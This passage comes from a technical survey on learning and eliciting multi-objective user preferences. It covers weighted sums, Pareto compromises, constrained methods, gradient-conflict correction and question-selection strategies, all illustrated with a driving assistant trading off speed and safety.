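Suppose the designer records "too slow" as a speed rating of 3 for trip A, and the model currently gives the trip 5 for speed and 7 for safety. Only speed has a rating, so the loss is (5 − 3)², or 4. Training lowers the speed score, and the loss doesn't depend on the safety score. Under a complete reading, the designer would record a 3 for safety as well. The loss would be the average of the two squared errors, (4 + 16)/2, or 10, and training would pull the safety score down towards 3, although the trip's safety is really 9.

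The same idea works for comparisons. The assistant can record "too slow" as "B beats A on speed" and "too risky" as "A beats B on safety". The Bradley-Terry loss is then

loss = log(1 + e^−s) + log(1 + e^−t),

where s is B's lead in the speed score and t is A's lead in the safety score. Each label has its own gap, so both gaps can grow. When both are 6, the loss is about 0.005, whereas a model with one score per trip could never get below 1.39.

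In a slightly more elaborate version, Wang and colleagues add random noise to the ratings and train the model to predict the noise, so eₖ is the error in that prediction. The trained model can start from pure noise and turn it into a set of 19 scores. Repeating this 32 times gives a range of scores for each attribute.

This model averaged 66.2 on reward-model benchmarks. Two models with the same training data and base language model but different scoring methods averaged 62.3 and 64.1. This comparison is evidence for the noise method, but it doesn't test the mask. Wang and colleagues also trained a single-score version on ordinary pairs of chosen and rejected answers, and it averaged 65.8. The two versions used different training data, but the 19 attributes gave at most a small advantage on these tests.

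A masked loss depends on correctly identifying which attribute each remark concerns. It also provides no training signal for an attribute the user never mentions. If a passenger comments only when a trip is slow, there are no examples of fast trips for training the speed score.

The larger problem is that the assistant still has to combine the scores to choose a trip. Wang and colleagues average all the attributes equally. For the driving assistant, this would make a point of speed worth a point of safety on every trip, which the user never said. In this example, the separate scores only recover the two numbers that each trip already had, so the trade-off rate between speed and safety has to come from somewhere else.

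### Trips that no weights can select

A weighted sum is the most common way to combine scores, but it can't select some good compromises, whatever the weights. Suppose roadworks rule out trip C, and the only compromise left scores 5.5 for both speed and safety. The user's true satisfaction with it would be 30.25, compared with 27 for A or B. With a weight of w on speed and 1 − w on safety, A and B still score 9 − 6w and 3 + 6w, so one of them always scores at least 6, while the compromise always scores 5.5. An assistant that picks the trip with the highest weighted sum would therefore never offer the one the user would like best, even if it scored speed and safety perfectly.

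Choosing the option with the highest weighted sum is like moving a straight line outwards across a graph of speed against safety until it touches the last available option. The compromise lies inside the line from A to B, so the moving line reaches A or B last, whatever the weights, and the compromise is never chosen. It is still on the Pareto front, which bends inwards there, because neither A nor B dominates it.

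He, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *One Model for All*, show a related failure in a simulated game where a fisherman can catch fish or gather wood. When they trained agents on weighted sums with nine different pairs of weights, one of the two activities tended to dominate. Their method also penalises the difference between the rewards the agent earns and the balance the user requested, and it followed that balance much more closely.

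Multiplying speed by safety would select the compromise, but the assistant would first have to learn that this is the right rule.

### Requirements and prices

Another way to reach such a trip is to set a minimum for one attribute and maximise the other. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces this approach to 1971. If the assistant looks for the fastest trip with safety of at least 5, it rejects B and picks the compromise over A. With trip C available again and a minimum of 6, it picks C, which is the right choice for this user.

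A minimum safety limit assumes that no gain in speed can compensate for falling below it, and that extra safety above it matters only for breaking ties. Neither assumption holds for the user in the running example.

| Available trips | Fastest with safety of at least 6 | True satisfaction | Rejected trip | True satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (6, 6) and (9, 5.5) | (6, 6) | 36 | (9, 5.5) | 49.5 |
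| (6.1, 6) and (6, 10) | (6.1, 6) | 36.6 | (6, 10) | 60 |

Safety is a requirement if no gain in speed would persuade the user to go below the limit. A legal speed limit or a minimum braking distance may work this way. Safety is tradeable if the user would accept a little less of it for a large enough gain in speed. The assistant can test which applies by offering a large gain for a small breach, such as (9, 5.5) instead of (6, 6). The user in the running example would accept, so safety is tradeable for them. The limit of 6 led to trip C only because C's safety score is exactly 6.

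A limit also implies an exchange rate between speed and safety, but the rate depends on the available trips instead of on the user. Suppose the assistant can choose any trip whose speed and safety add up to 12. Raising the minimum safety from 6 to 7 moves the best trip from (6, 6) to (5, 7), which gives up one point of speed for one point of safety. On a worse road, the same point of safety might require giving up three points of speed. The limit would still require that trade, even though the user might not want to give up that much speed.

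*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) added limits to learning from human feedback. According to *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (Gong, Varakantham and Kumar, 2026), Safe RLHF learns separate reward and cost models from human feedback, then trains the system to earn a high reward while keeping the cost within bounds. People have to compare behaviours on both reward and cost. Gong and colleagues consider the method effective for language models but less suitable for long control tasks such as driving, where errors in the two models can build up.

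Their own method skips both models. People compare pairs of short stretches of behaviour on everything except safety, and label each stretch as safe or unsafe. The system then learns its behaviour directly by minimising

preference loss + ν × (δ − average probability of the correct safety label).

The probability of the correct label is high if training has made a safe stretch more likely, or an unsafe one less likely, than it was under a reference system. The designer chooses δ, the lowest acceptable average, and training adjusts the multiplier ν to meet it. The multiplier rises when the average is below δ, which gives safety more influence, and falls, though never below zero, when the average is above δ.

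Gong and colleagues tested the method on simulated control tasks, using feedback generated from known rewards and costs, and on a driving task, using feedback from people. It completed more of the driving task and behaved safely more often than either an adapted version of *Safe RLHF* or a system trained only on preferences.

The labels are easy to give, but they leave out how safe or unsafe something was. If the user calls trip B unsafe and trip C safe, the limit could be anywhere between 3 and 6. The method also requires that people can set safety aside when they compare trips on everything else.

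Applying the limit to an average also allows individual trips to fall below it. An assistant that takes trip A one time in three and trip B otherwise has an average safety of 5 and an average speed of 7. It meets a minimum average safety of 5 and is faster on average than the (5.5, 5.5) trip, but two-thirds of its trips have a safety of only 3. A passenger who considers safety a requirement presumably wants every trip to meet the minimum.

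Some users have both a requirement and a preference for the same attribute. *Interactive Multi-Objective Probabilistic Preference Learning with Soft and Hard Bounds* (2025) represents the requirement as a hard bound and the preference as a soft bound. For the driving assistant, a hard bound could exclude every trip with a safety score below 4, while a soft bound of 6 could mark the level the user would like to reach.

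### Mixing options at random

Randomising can be a deliberate way to compromise. In *Preference learning along multiple criteria*, Bhatia, Pananjady and colleagues (2020) ask people to compare options on one criterion at a time, then look for a random mixture of options that does acceptably well on all of them. They call this mixture the Blackwell winner, after the mathematician David Blackwell.

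The designer first chooses a target set of acceptable combinations of win rates. For example, the set might require a mixture to win at least 40% of comparisons on speed and at least 40% on safety. For each possible mixture, the method finds the opponent against which that mixture falls furthest short of the target. The Blackwell winner is the mixture whose worst shortfall is smallest.

| Choice | Speed win rate against B | Safety win rate against A | Largest shortfall from 40% |
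|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 0% | 50% | 40 points |
| Always B | 50% | 0% | 40 points |
| Always C | 0% | 0% | 40 points |
| A or B with equal chance | 25% | 25% | 15 points |

The table counts a comparison of a trip with itself as half a win. The even mixture of A and B is the Blackwell winner among all mixtures of the three trips. This is a poor result for the user in the running example, who gets a satisfaction of 27 from either A or B and would get 36 from C. The method records only which trip wins on each attribute, so it doesn't account for C losing by half as much as A or B does.

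Bhatia and colleagues prove that the approach is more general than weighting the criteria. For any set of weights, some target set gives the same winner, but there are Blackwell winners that no weights can single out.

The researchers tested it on simulated driving. Fifty people compared five driving policies on an empty road, a road with cones and a road with other cars. For each pair, they answered which policy was less aggressive, more predictable, quicker, more conservative and less likely to crash, and which they preferred overall. One policy won the overall comparison and also came first under all nine sets of weights the researchers tried, including the average of participants' self-reported weights.

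The researchers fixed two target sets in advance. The first emphasised a low risk of collision, and the second also limited the combined score for aggressiveness and collision risk. Each produced a mixture, and 41 people compared the two mixtures with the original policies. The second mixture beat the overall favourite, with 66% of participants preferring it (p = 0.03), but 71% preferred the favourite to the first mixture. The significance test did not correct for testing two mixtures. The researchers leave the choice of target set to the designer, who needs to know something about the user's trade-offs to choose well. The votes also pool many people, so they don't show that any one person's conflicting preferences were better served.

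In this study's mixtures, the car drew a new policy every 18 time steps, so each 80-step drive could combine several styles, whereas a coin flip before departure would have fixed one style for the whole drive. Passengers may have liked the blend itself. If the driving assistant could alternate between the styles of trips A and B within one trip, the result might be closer to trip C than to either of them.

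### When training steps conflict

The methods above mostly choose from a list of options, but a chatbot generates new answers, so its developers have to build the compromise into training. Each objective has its own loss, and training moves the model's parameters in the direction opposite to the loss's gradient, which is the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Gradients conflict when a step that lowers one loss raises another.

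Developers usually add the gradients together in proportion to the weights. The resulting step may harm the objective with the smaller weight, even when a slightly different step would have improved both. Conflict-averse gradient descent, a method from 2021, looks near the weighted gradient for a step that does more for whichever objective would gain least. Chen and colleagues found that, in language models, this correction can go too far and favour the objective that the user cares less about. They therefore cap it. For two objectives, a training step works as follows:

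1. Calculate the gradients g₁ and g₂ of the two losses.
2. Combine them using the user's weights: g₀ = w₁g₁ + w₂g₂.
3. Find correction weights p₁ and p₂, which add up to 1. They minimise G·g₀ + c‖g₀‖‖G‖, where G = p₁g₁ + p₂g₂ and c sets the strength of the correction. This gives more weight to the objective that g₀ neglects.
4. Reduce p₁ to w₁ if it is larger, and do the same for p₂ and w₂.
5. Recalculate G with the capped weights, scale it to length c‖g₀‖, and add it to g₀. Then move the parameters a small distance in the opposite direction.

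Chen and colleagues illustrate the cap with two objectives that disagree about every pair of answers. The user puts 5% of the weight on the first and 95% on the second. Without a cap, the correction weights are 0.69 and 0.31, so the correction mainly favors the first objective and partly opposes the weighted gradient. Capping the first weight at 0.05 makes the correction point in almost the same direction as the weighted gradient.

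| After 100 steps | Loss on the 5% objective | Loss on the 95% objective | Weighted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1.41 | 0.41 | 0.46 |
| Weighted gradient only | 2.87 | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| Correction without the cap | 1.77 | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| Correction with the cap | 2.19 | 0.12 | 0.22 |

All three methods make the minor objective worse, because no step can satisfy two opposite labels on the same pair. The capped correction worsens it less than plain weighting does, but results in a slightly higher weighted loss.

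The researchers tested the method on Reddit posts with two summaries each. People had chosen the better summary, and the shorter one counted as more concise. In 60% of the 92,858 examples, the better summary was longer. With both Qwen 3 and Llama 3 models, the method gave better combinations of quality and conciseness than two rival methods across five sets of weights. When quality had 80% of the weight, all three methods improved the Llama model's quality, but only the new one also made its summaries more concise. The other 40% of examples had no direct conflict, which made it possible to improve both.

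A second experiment traded off helpfulness against harmlessness in two versions each of Qwen 3 and Gemma 3. GPT-5.1 compared the answers and gave priority to harmlessness. With 80% of the weight on helpfulness, the new method won 53% to 77% of comparisons against each of the two competing methods on all four models. With equal weights, it won 47% to 71%, falling just below half in three of the eight pairings of model and competing method.

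Chen and colleagues prove that training can converge only where no small step would lower either the weighted loss or all the separate losses at once. The weights therefore still determine where training can settle. The proof doesn't guarantee the best overall trade-off, and it assumes that every step uses the whole dataset, whereas the experiments used small batches. The method makes better use of the weights it is given, but it provides no way to check whether they are the right ones.

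### Models that take the weights as an input

If a developer fixes the weights before training, a user who wants a different balance needs a different model. *Dynamic Weights in Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) avoided this in simpler systems by giving the weights to a neural network as an extra input. In *Personalized Soups* (2023), Jang, Kim and colleagues saw no straightforward way to do the same with a language model. They trained a separate model for each preference, such as concise or friendly answers, and averaged the models' parameters to suit each user.

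Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, put the weights in the prompt by starting each request with a line such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful." During training, they draw a set of weights, have the model answer, and reward the answer with the weighted sum of its scores on each objective. One test question was which animals a person could hunt for fun. The trained model listed animals when all the weight was on helpfulness, added advice about licences and local laws when the weights were equal, and refused to answer when all the weight was on harmlessness.

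Training this single model took 8.95 hours of computing on one graphics processor, compared with 101.94 hours for eleven models with fixed weights. Its trade-offs between harmlessness and helpfulness were at least as good as theirs. Training on one pair of objectives also taught the model to follow weights more generally. When the researchers changed the prompt to another pair, its answers covered a range four to five times as wide as the untrained model's answers to the same prompts.

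Results depended heavily on which attribute weights were used in training. Training mostly on balanced weights worked well for harmlessness and helpfulness, but for humour and helpfulness it left the model with a narrow range of behaviour. Lee and colleagues therefore keep shifting training towards the weights for which the model currently gets the lowest reward.

He and colleagues also give the weights to a single model as numbers at the start of the prompt. They measure results by hypervolume, the size of the region that the model's options dominate. For the driving assistant, trips A and B dominate an area of 45 on a graph of speed against safety, and adding trip C increases the area to 54. With humour and helpfulness as the objectives, their model reached 14.2, while the best of three other methods reached 6.8. With harmlessness and helpfulness, the figures were 10.2 and 9.3.

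The balance of the model's scores also followed the order of the requested weights perfectly, as it did for separately trained models. The model still worked with weights that were not used in training. Reward models scored the answers in both studies, so the results show that the systems follow numerical weights, but not that users were happier with the answers.

### Whether users can state their weights

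A user can only benefit from such a model if they know which weights to ask for. *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making* (2019) gives the example of a patient choosing a treatment, who would find it very hard to specify an exact rule for every trade-off in advance. Bhatia and colleagues' participants did report weights for the five driving criteria. The average weights were almost equal, from 0.18 to 0.22, and the policy they favored lost to the second mixture. The averages were therefore a poor guide to what most participants preferred, though averages can hide large differences between people.

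The effect of a weight also depends on the units of the scores. If speed ran from 0 to 100 instead of 0 to 10, equal weights would give trip B a score of 46.5 and trip A a score of 19.5, although the two tie on the original scale. Similarly, the effect of "80% harmless" depends on how widely the harmlessness and helpfulness scores vary, which a user can't know.

Even a user who understood the units and knew their own preferences could mislead the assistant. At trip A, the user in the running example would give up three points of safety for a point of speed, at the margin. If the assistant asks for weights there, an honest user will answer 0.75 for speed and 0.25 for safety. With these weights, B scores 7.5, C scores 6 and A scores 4.5, so the assistant switches to trip B. At B, the same user will answer 0.25 for speed and 0.75 for safety, so the assistant switches back to A. It could go back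 and forth indefinitely without offering trip C.

The answers are still useful if the assistant takes only a small step before asking again. From A, it could move to (4, 8), where the honest weight on speed is 0.67, then to (5, 7), where it is 0.58, and then to C, where it is 0.5 and the user no longer wants to move in either direction. This takes four questions, even with only two attributes and trips that are conveniently lined up between A and C.

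In *Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a person instead sees two stretches of behaviour and a set of weights, and says which stretch is better under those weights. Drago and colleagues point out that this reveals information that ordinary comparisons cannot. The method suits an expert teaching a system about its objectives. A passenger may find it easier to say which of two trips they would rather take than which is better for someone who puts 70% of the weight on speed.

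Users can also choose without stating any weights. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) describes algorithms that keep only the options that are best for some set of weights, then let the user pick one. This is less work for the user, but they would never see the (5.5, 5.5) trip. An assistant that removed only dominated trips would keep it, although the list could become too long to read. An assistant could also infer the weights from the user's choices, as Shao and colleagues do and as *Preference Elicitation for Step-Wise Explanations in Logic Puzzles* (2025) does for explanations of puzzles.

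## Choosing questions that reveal a trade-off

Preference elicitation means choosing questions whose answers reveal what the user wants. So far, the driving assistant has relied on remarks the user volunteered, which left out the trade-off rate. If it asks the user to choose between carefully selected trips, it can learn that rate from a few answers.

In the method described in Keeney and Raiffa's 1976 textbook, an analyst asks how much of one attribute a person would give up for a fixed gain in another, then adjusts the offer until the person is indifferent between accepting and refusing it. Current algorithms mostly automate the choice of the next question.

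### Setting one attribute against another

A question reveals a trade-off only if each option is better than the other in some respect. A trip marked (4, 9) for speed and safety dominates trip A, marked (3, 9), so anyone who likes speed picks it, however much they value safety.

Suppose the assistant assumes a weighted sum, with a weight of w on speed and 1 − w on safety. It offers one more point of speed in exchange for x points of safety. The user gains from this if w is greater than x(1 − w), which means that

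w > x / (1 + x).

An offer with x = 1 tests whether w is above 0.5, one with x = 4 tests whether it is above 0.8, and one with x = 0 tests only whether the user likes speed at all. By choosing x, the assistant decides where to divide the range of weights that are still possible.

### Finding a rate by bisection

People find it hard to say how much of one thing they would give up for another, but they can usually accept or refuse a specific trade. Suppose the assistant wants to know how many points of safety the user would give up, starting from trip A, for one more point of speed, and it knows the amount is between 0 and 4. It can use bisection, which means offering the trade at the middle of the range (2 points of safety for one of speed), discarding the half that the user's reply rules out, and repeating with the half that remains.

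| Trip offered instead of A | Safety given up | True satisfaction (A gives 27) | User's answer | Range left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 7) | 2 | 28 | Better than A | 2 to 4 |
| (4, 6) | 3 | 24 | Worse than A | 2 to 3 |
| (4, 6.5) | 2.5 | 26 | Worse than A | 2 to 2.5 |
| (4, 6.75) | 2.25 | 27 | As good as A | 2.25 |

The search happens to hit the exact answer on the fourth question. In general, six questions narrow a range of 4 to about 0.06.

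The user would answer the same question very differently at trip B, where one more point of speed is worth only 0.3 points of safety, because 10 × 2.7 is still 27. If the assistant applied the rate from A at B, it would offer a trip marked (10, 0.75), and the user's satisfaction would fall from 27 to 7.5. A rate holds only near the trip where the assistant asked for it, so an assistant that plans many kinds of trip has to ask about several trips. Each further attribute, such as comfort, adds another rate to find.

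Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues (2006), in *Constraint-based Optimization and Utility Elicitation using the Minimax Decision Criterion*, build on another classic question, the standard gamble. The user chooses between an option and a gamble that gives either the best or the worst possible outcome. Suppose the best trip is (10, 10), with a satisfaction of 100, and the worst is (0, 0), with a satisfaction of 0. A user who judges gambles by their average satisfaction prefers trip C to a 30% chance of the best trip, but prefers a 40% chance to C. Bisection would find that the user is indifferent at 36% for C and 27% for A. Because every gamble uses the same two outcomes, the answers show that C is better than A and by how much. However, the user has to think about probabilities and extreme trips, and people's answers can depend on how the question is asked.

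### Asking only what the decision needs

An assistant often doesn't need the exact rate to choose well. Like Lazzati and Metelli, Boutilier and colleagues pick the option with the smallest maximum regret, a rule called minimax regret. An option's regret at a given weight is how far its score falls short of the best available score, and its maximum regret is the largest gap over the weights still possible. Boutilier and colleagues also use regret to choose questions and to decide when to stop asking.

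Suppose the assistant knows that w lies between 0.2 and 0.8.

| Trip | Score | Weight at which regret is largest | Best trip at that weight | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 − 6w | 0.8 | B, with 7.8 | 7.8 − 4.2 = 3.6 |
| B | 3 + 6w | 0.2 | A, with 7.8 | 7.8 − 4.2 = 3.6 |
| C | 6 | 0.2 or 0.8 | A or B, with 7.8 | 7.8 − 6 = 1.8 |

Without asking anything, the assistant can recommend C and guarantee that no other trip is more than 1.8 better. If that gap is too large, it can ask the user to compare A with B. If the user truthfully answers that A is better, then w is below 0.5, so A scores higher than B and C at every remaining weight and the regret of choosing A is zero. The assistant can then stop asking questions, even though a point of speed could still be worth anywhere from a quarter of a point of safety to almost a whole point.

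*RIGA* (2023) describes the general procedure, which is to keep asking questions until the minimax regret falls to a chosen tolerance. If the tolerance is zero and the model of the user is right, the procedure ends with the user's preferred option.

The number of questions needed depends heavily on how the system picks them. One strategy that Boutilier and colleagues tested always halves the widest remaining range of any unknown value. If the model has n unknown values whose ranges add up to m, this strategy guarantees that regret is at most ε after n log₂(m/ε) questions. With 10 unknown values, for example, 70 questions are enough to bring a total range of 100 below 1, because every 10 questions halve it.

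Another strategy asks only about the features of the currently recommended option and its strongest rival. It has no comparable guarantee but did much better in simulations. In a car-rental task with about 62 billion possible configurations, it cut the maximum regret from 18% of the best achievable value to under 2% after 80 questions, and to almost zero after 160. In a house-buying task, it cut regret from 40% to under 5% after about 120 questions. Halving the widest range was slower because it often asked about combinations of features that no available car or house had. The simulated users always answered correctly, and few people would answer 80 questions to rent a car.

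### Detecting a user whom the model does not fit

These guarantees fail for the user in the running example, because no weighted sum can rank C above both A and B.

The assistant starts with a good recommendation, C, which has the lowest maximum regret. Boutilier and colleagues suggest that a system using comparisons should ask the user to compare the recommended option with its strongest rival, so suppose the assistant asks the user to choose between C and A. The user truthfully picks C. The assistant infers that w is at least 0.5, and at every such weight B scores at least as high as C. It therefore switches to B, calculates a regret of zero and stops. The user's satisfaction falls from 36 to 27 because they truthfully chose C.

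The assistant could detect the problem by asking a question whose answer its model already predicts. The model now predicts that the user will like B at least as much as C. If the user clearly prefers C, and does so again when the assistant repeats the question, the model is probably wrong, because a slip is unlikely to explain both answers. The assistant could also compare the user's trade-off rates at two trips. An answer of 2.25 at trip A implies a weight of 0.69 on speed, and an answer of 0.3 at trip B implies a weight of 0.23. If a weighted sum described the user's preferences, the two weights would be equal.

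Boutilier and colleagues' strategies never include such check questions. They use only questions to which either answer would fit everything the user has said before. This saves effort, but it means that no answer can expose a mistake in the model. *Adaptive Preference Elicitation in Preference Robust CPT-Based Shortfall* (2026) gives an example of the harm this can do. A person follows cumulative prospect theory, in which people distort probabilities, but the system assumes expected utility. The person's truthful answers lead the system to rule out their true utility function. More questions of the same kind cannot bring it back, because each answer only removes possibilities.

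Learning is far slower when the designer assumes as little as possible about the user. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) considers people about whom the system knows only that more of each attribute is never worse. It proves that finding the best outcome for two such people jointly can require an amount of information that grows exponentially with the number of attributes. Learning both people's preferences exactly must be at least as hard, because a system that had done so could find that outcome without further questions. It is more practical to start with a simple model, include a few check questions, and move to a richer model, such as speed multiplied by safety, if the checks fail.

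### Choosing the most informative question

Minimax regret takes no account of which weights are more likely. Bayesian methods give each possible weight a probability and update it after every answer. They measure uncertainty by entropy, which is H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each weight. Entropy is zero when one weight is certain. A common rule is to ask the question with the highest expected information gain:

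gain = H before asking − Σ (probability of each answer × H after that answer).

Suppose w is equally likely to be 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8, so the entropy is 2 bits, and the user makes no mistakes.

| Question | Who picks the second trip | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| A or (4, 9)? | Everyone | 0 bits |
| A or (4, 7)? | Only users with w = 0.8 | 0.81 bits |
| A or B? | Users with w = 0.6 or 0.8 | 1 bit |

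The middle question has a one-in-four chance of settling the weight and a three-in-four chance of leaving three possibilities, whose entropy is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. The gain is 2 − 0.75 × 1.58, or about 0.81 bits. Asking about A and B is better because either answer removes half the possibilities.

The calculation changes only slightly if people make mistakes. If the user gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, picking A over B raises the probabilities of the weights 0.2 and 0.4 to 45% each and lowers those of the other two to 5% each. No weight is ruled out, and if the user later picks B over A, all four return to 25%. The expected information gain from the question falls from 1 bit to 0.53 bits.

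An assistant that asked whichever question had the least predictable answer might ask the user to choose between two almost identical trips. The formula also avoids this mistake because, under the Bradley-Terry model, the answer would be close to a coin toss whatever the user's weights. It would reveal hardly anything about them, so the expected gain would be near zero.

Information about the weights isn't always useful for the decision. If an error-free user picks A over B, w could still be 0.2 or 0.4, so one bit of uncertainty remains. Trip A is best at both weights, so a minimax-regret rule would stop asking questions, but an assistant that chose questions only to learn the weights would ask another. Mikkola and colleagues use a Bayesian rule that is closer to the decision, choosing the question that is expected to improve most on the best option found so far.

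Boutilier and colleagues have reservations about Bayesian methods because sensible starting probabilities are hard to obtain for complicated preferences, and because a recommendation that is good on average can still turn out badly for an individual user. Probabilities can still help the system choose questions, even if it uses worst-case regret to make the recommendation.

### How many comparisons are enough

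Shao and colleagues prove that a system can learn a user's weights on k objectives from a number of comparisons proportional to k log(k/ε), where ε is the smallest difference in value that the user can notice. With a proportionality constant of 1, a base-2 logarithm and ε = 0.05, this would be about 11 comparisons for two objectives and 41 for six. The actual constant is unknown, so the formula is more useful for estimating how the number of comparisons grows than for estimating the number itself.

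The method turns comparisons into equations. Suppose a different passenger gives speed a weight of 2 and safety a weight of 3, and notices only differences above 0.2. For this passenger, A is worth 33 and B is worth 27.

1. The assistant asks the passenger to compare A with B. The passenger picks A, which becomes the benchmark.
2. It then offers a choice between B for certain and a chance p of A, with no trip at all otherwise. Staying at home is worth 0, so the gamble is worth 33p.
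3. Bisection tries p at 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 and 0.8125. The passenger picks B, B and then the gamble, and cannot tell the last pair apart (27 against 26.8).
4. The assistant concludes that B is worth 0.8125 times as much as A. Solving the equation gives a weight on safety 1.52 times the weight on speed, close to the true figure of 1.5.

Five questions are enough here. With more objectives, the system needs an equation for each, and it has to choose trips or policies that differ enough for the equations to be reliable. The upper bound on the loss from the final choice shrinks only with the cube root of ε, the smallest difference the user can notice, so halving the bound requires a user who can notice differences an eighth as large. Shao and colleagues leave open whether a better bound is possible.

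Zilberstein and colleagues show that any comparison-based method needs at least on the order of d log(1/ε) comparisons to learn the weights on d attributes to within an error of ε, when d is 2 or more. Attribute-wise binary search, a method from 2024, comes close to this minimum. Zilberstein and colleagues' method has a weaker guarantee but handles mistakes better. It starts with questions that cut through the middle of the remaining weights, much as bisection does. It then keeps a list of hypothetical outcomes and removes those that cannot be best under any weights that fit the answers.

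In simulations with six attributes, the new method needed about as many questions as attribute-wise binary search. Even 250 random questions were not enough to reach the target accuracy. When the simulated users made errors, the new method's estimates were 30% more accurate than binary search's.

The researchers then used it with 26 people, who compared possible results of a national system for allocating donor hearts. Each option listed six outcomes, including years of life gained and the share of patients who survive a year on the waiting list. People could also answer "too close to call". Learning one person's weights took 17 to 74 questions, with an average of 40. Each person then answered 10 random check questions, and their learned weights predicted 76% of the answers, or 80% excluding "too close to call" answers. The researchers learned each person's weights separately before averaging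 them, so these figures are direct evidence about individuals. The figures cover only people who finished, and those who gave up did so after 8.3 questions on average.

### Planning the questions in advance

Choosing each question after the previous answer can require a lot of computation. Optimal experimental design, a branch of statistics, offers a way to plan a whole set of questions beforehand. The usual measure of a question's value is its Fisher information, which reflects how much the chances of the different answers change when the unknown weights change. For two trips and the Bradley-Terry model, it is

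information = p(1 − p) × (difference in speed − difference in safety)²,

where p is the chance that the user picks the first trip.

The best question depends on w, the weight the assistant is trying to learn. If w is 0.5, asking the user to choose between A and B has a value of 0.25 × 12², or 36, while asking about A and C has a value of only 9. If w is 0.8, the user will almost certainly pick B over A, so the value of that question falls to 3.7, slightly below the 4.4 for the question about A and C.

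Schacht, Sheebaelhamd and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Personalization of Generative Models via Optimal Experimental Design*, avoid this problem by treating every option as equally likely to be chosen. This simplification lets them efficiently find the best plan for a whole set of questions. They also prove that more Fisher information gives a tighter limit on the error in the learned weights, and describe a version that collects answers in batches and updates the plan between them.

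An experiment used the method to personalise an image generator. The language model GPT-4.1-mini played the user and repeatedly picked which of four images best matched a style, such as watercolour or film noir. The learned weights predicted about 60% of its choices on new questions, compared with 25% for random guessing. Accuracy was about the same whether the system had learned from 60 choices or 300. With randomly selected questions, accuracy fell when there were fewer choices. The test shows that planned questions can make better use of answers, but because no people took part, it doesn't show how tiring people would find the questions.

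The simplification works for images, because a designer cannot know in advance whether a user likes watercolours, but it works less well for speed and safety. The assistant would give a fairly high value of 6.25 to a choice between trips (8, 9) and (2, 8), although the first trip is better on both measures and almost everyone would pick it.

### Groups of trips and sliders

A single trip can misrepresent how a system behaves, since even a reckless driver may complete one without trouble. Shao and colleagues therefore let the user compare small sets of possible trips, in which each trip has a probability. For example, the user might choose between a road that takes 40 minutes nine times out of ten and three hours otherwise, and a subway ride that always takes an hour. With k objectives, k + 1 trips are always enough to represent a policy's average results exactly.

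Hwang, Weihs and colleagues (2023), in *Promptable Behaviors*, asked people to compare groups of robot runs instead of single runs. The robot searched a house for an object, and its behaviour depended on weights for five objectives, such as speed, exploration and safety. All the runs in a group used the same weights. People answered with a given scenario in mind, such as a quiet search while a child sleeps. The researchers then compared the learned weights with weights chosen by experts, using a similarity score that equals 1 when the two sets have the same proportions.

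| Runs in each group | Questions | Runs watched | Similarity to the experts' weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 100 | 0.358 |
| 1 | 500 | 1,000 | 0.897 |
| 2 | 25 | 100 | 0.935 |
| 5 | 10 | 100 | 0.862 |

Grouping produced much better weights from the same number of runs. People answered fewer questions but spent no less time watching, since 25 questions about pairs of runs involve as many runs as 50 questions about single ones. Hwang and colleagues also used a different calculation to learn from groups, which may explain part of the improvement. In a separate test, people judged whether the resulting behaviour suited the scenario. The success rate was 65% with groups of two and 55% with single runs.

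A slider also gets more information from each answer. The user moves it to their favourite point along a line of options, and Mikkola and colleagues treat that choice as a win over every other point on the line. They tested this with a task in which the user positions and rotates a molecule on a surface. For the driving assistant, a slider could run from trip A to trip B through every trip whose speed and safety add up to 12. Our user would stop at C, so one answer would find their favourite. It would also show that the weighted-sum model is wrong, because a user who fit that model would move the slider to one end unless they liked every trip on it equally. As with comparisons, the slider has to trade one attribute against another, because if it changed only speed, everyone who likes speed would move it to the maximum.

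### Effort and inconsistent answers

The figures below come from different tasks and define success differently, so they show rough scale and not a ranking.

| Method | Number of questions | What the user does | Effect of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bisection | 4 in the example, for one rate at one trip | Accepts or refuses a small trade | Discards the half of the range that holds the true rate |
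| Minimax regret | 80 to 120 in large simulated tasks | Judges one feature at a time, or compares two options | Can rule out the true weights without any sign of trouble |
| Expected information gain | Depends on the starting probabilities | Usually compares two options | Shifts the probabilities, and later answers can shift them back |
| Zilberstein and colleagues' method | About 40 for six attributes | Compares two lists of six outcomes | Makes the weights less accurate, but gradually |
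| Group comparisons | 25 for five objectives | Watches four runs per question | Can rule out weights close to the true ones |
| Slider | 1 in the example | Finds the best point on a line | Leaves the system more uncertain about that attribute |

Reducing the number of questions often makes each one harder to answer. Mikkola and colleagues warn that a slider becomes harder to use as it changes more attributes at once. Language models can put questions into everyday words, but choosing between two lists of six outcomes is still hard.

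Bisection is the easiest method to correct after a user gives a wrong answer. Suppose the user mistakenly refuses (4, 7) in the first question at trip A. The assistant then searches between 0 and 2, and the user accepts every further offer, so the estimate rises towards 2. When a search ends at the edge of its range, the answer that set that edge may have been wrong, and the assistant can check by repeating the question.

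Methods that rule out weights need a way to tolerate wrong answers. *Multi-Attribute Utility Preference Robust Optimization* (2023) lets the designer assume that at most a fixed share of the answers is wrong. If the share is 10%, the system keeps every utility function that contradicts no more than one answer in ten. *Robust Active Preference Elicitation* (2020) allows for random variation in how the user values the options, including when it chooses questions. In its tests, the recommendations became only slightly worse when the designer misjudged the size of the variation.

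Allowing for mistakes can also hide a poor model. The user in the running example truthfully says that C is better than A and better than B. If the assistant assumes that one of these answers may be a slip, every weight from 0 to 1 fits again, and it learns nothing from two correct answers. Repeating both questions would help show whether either answer was a slip.

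## Asking and explaining in ordinary language

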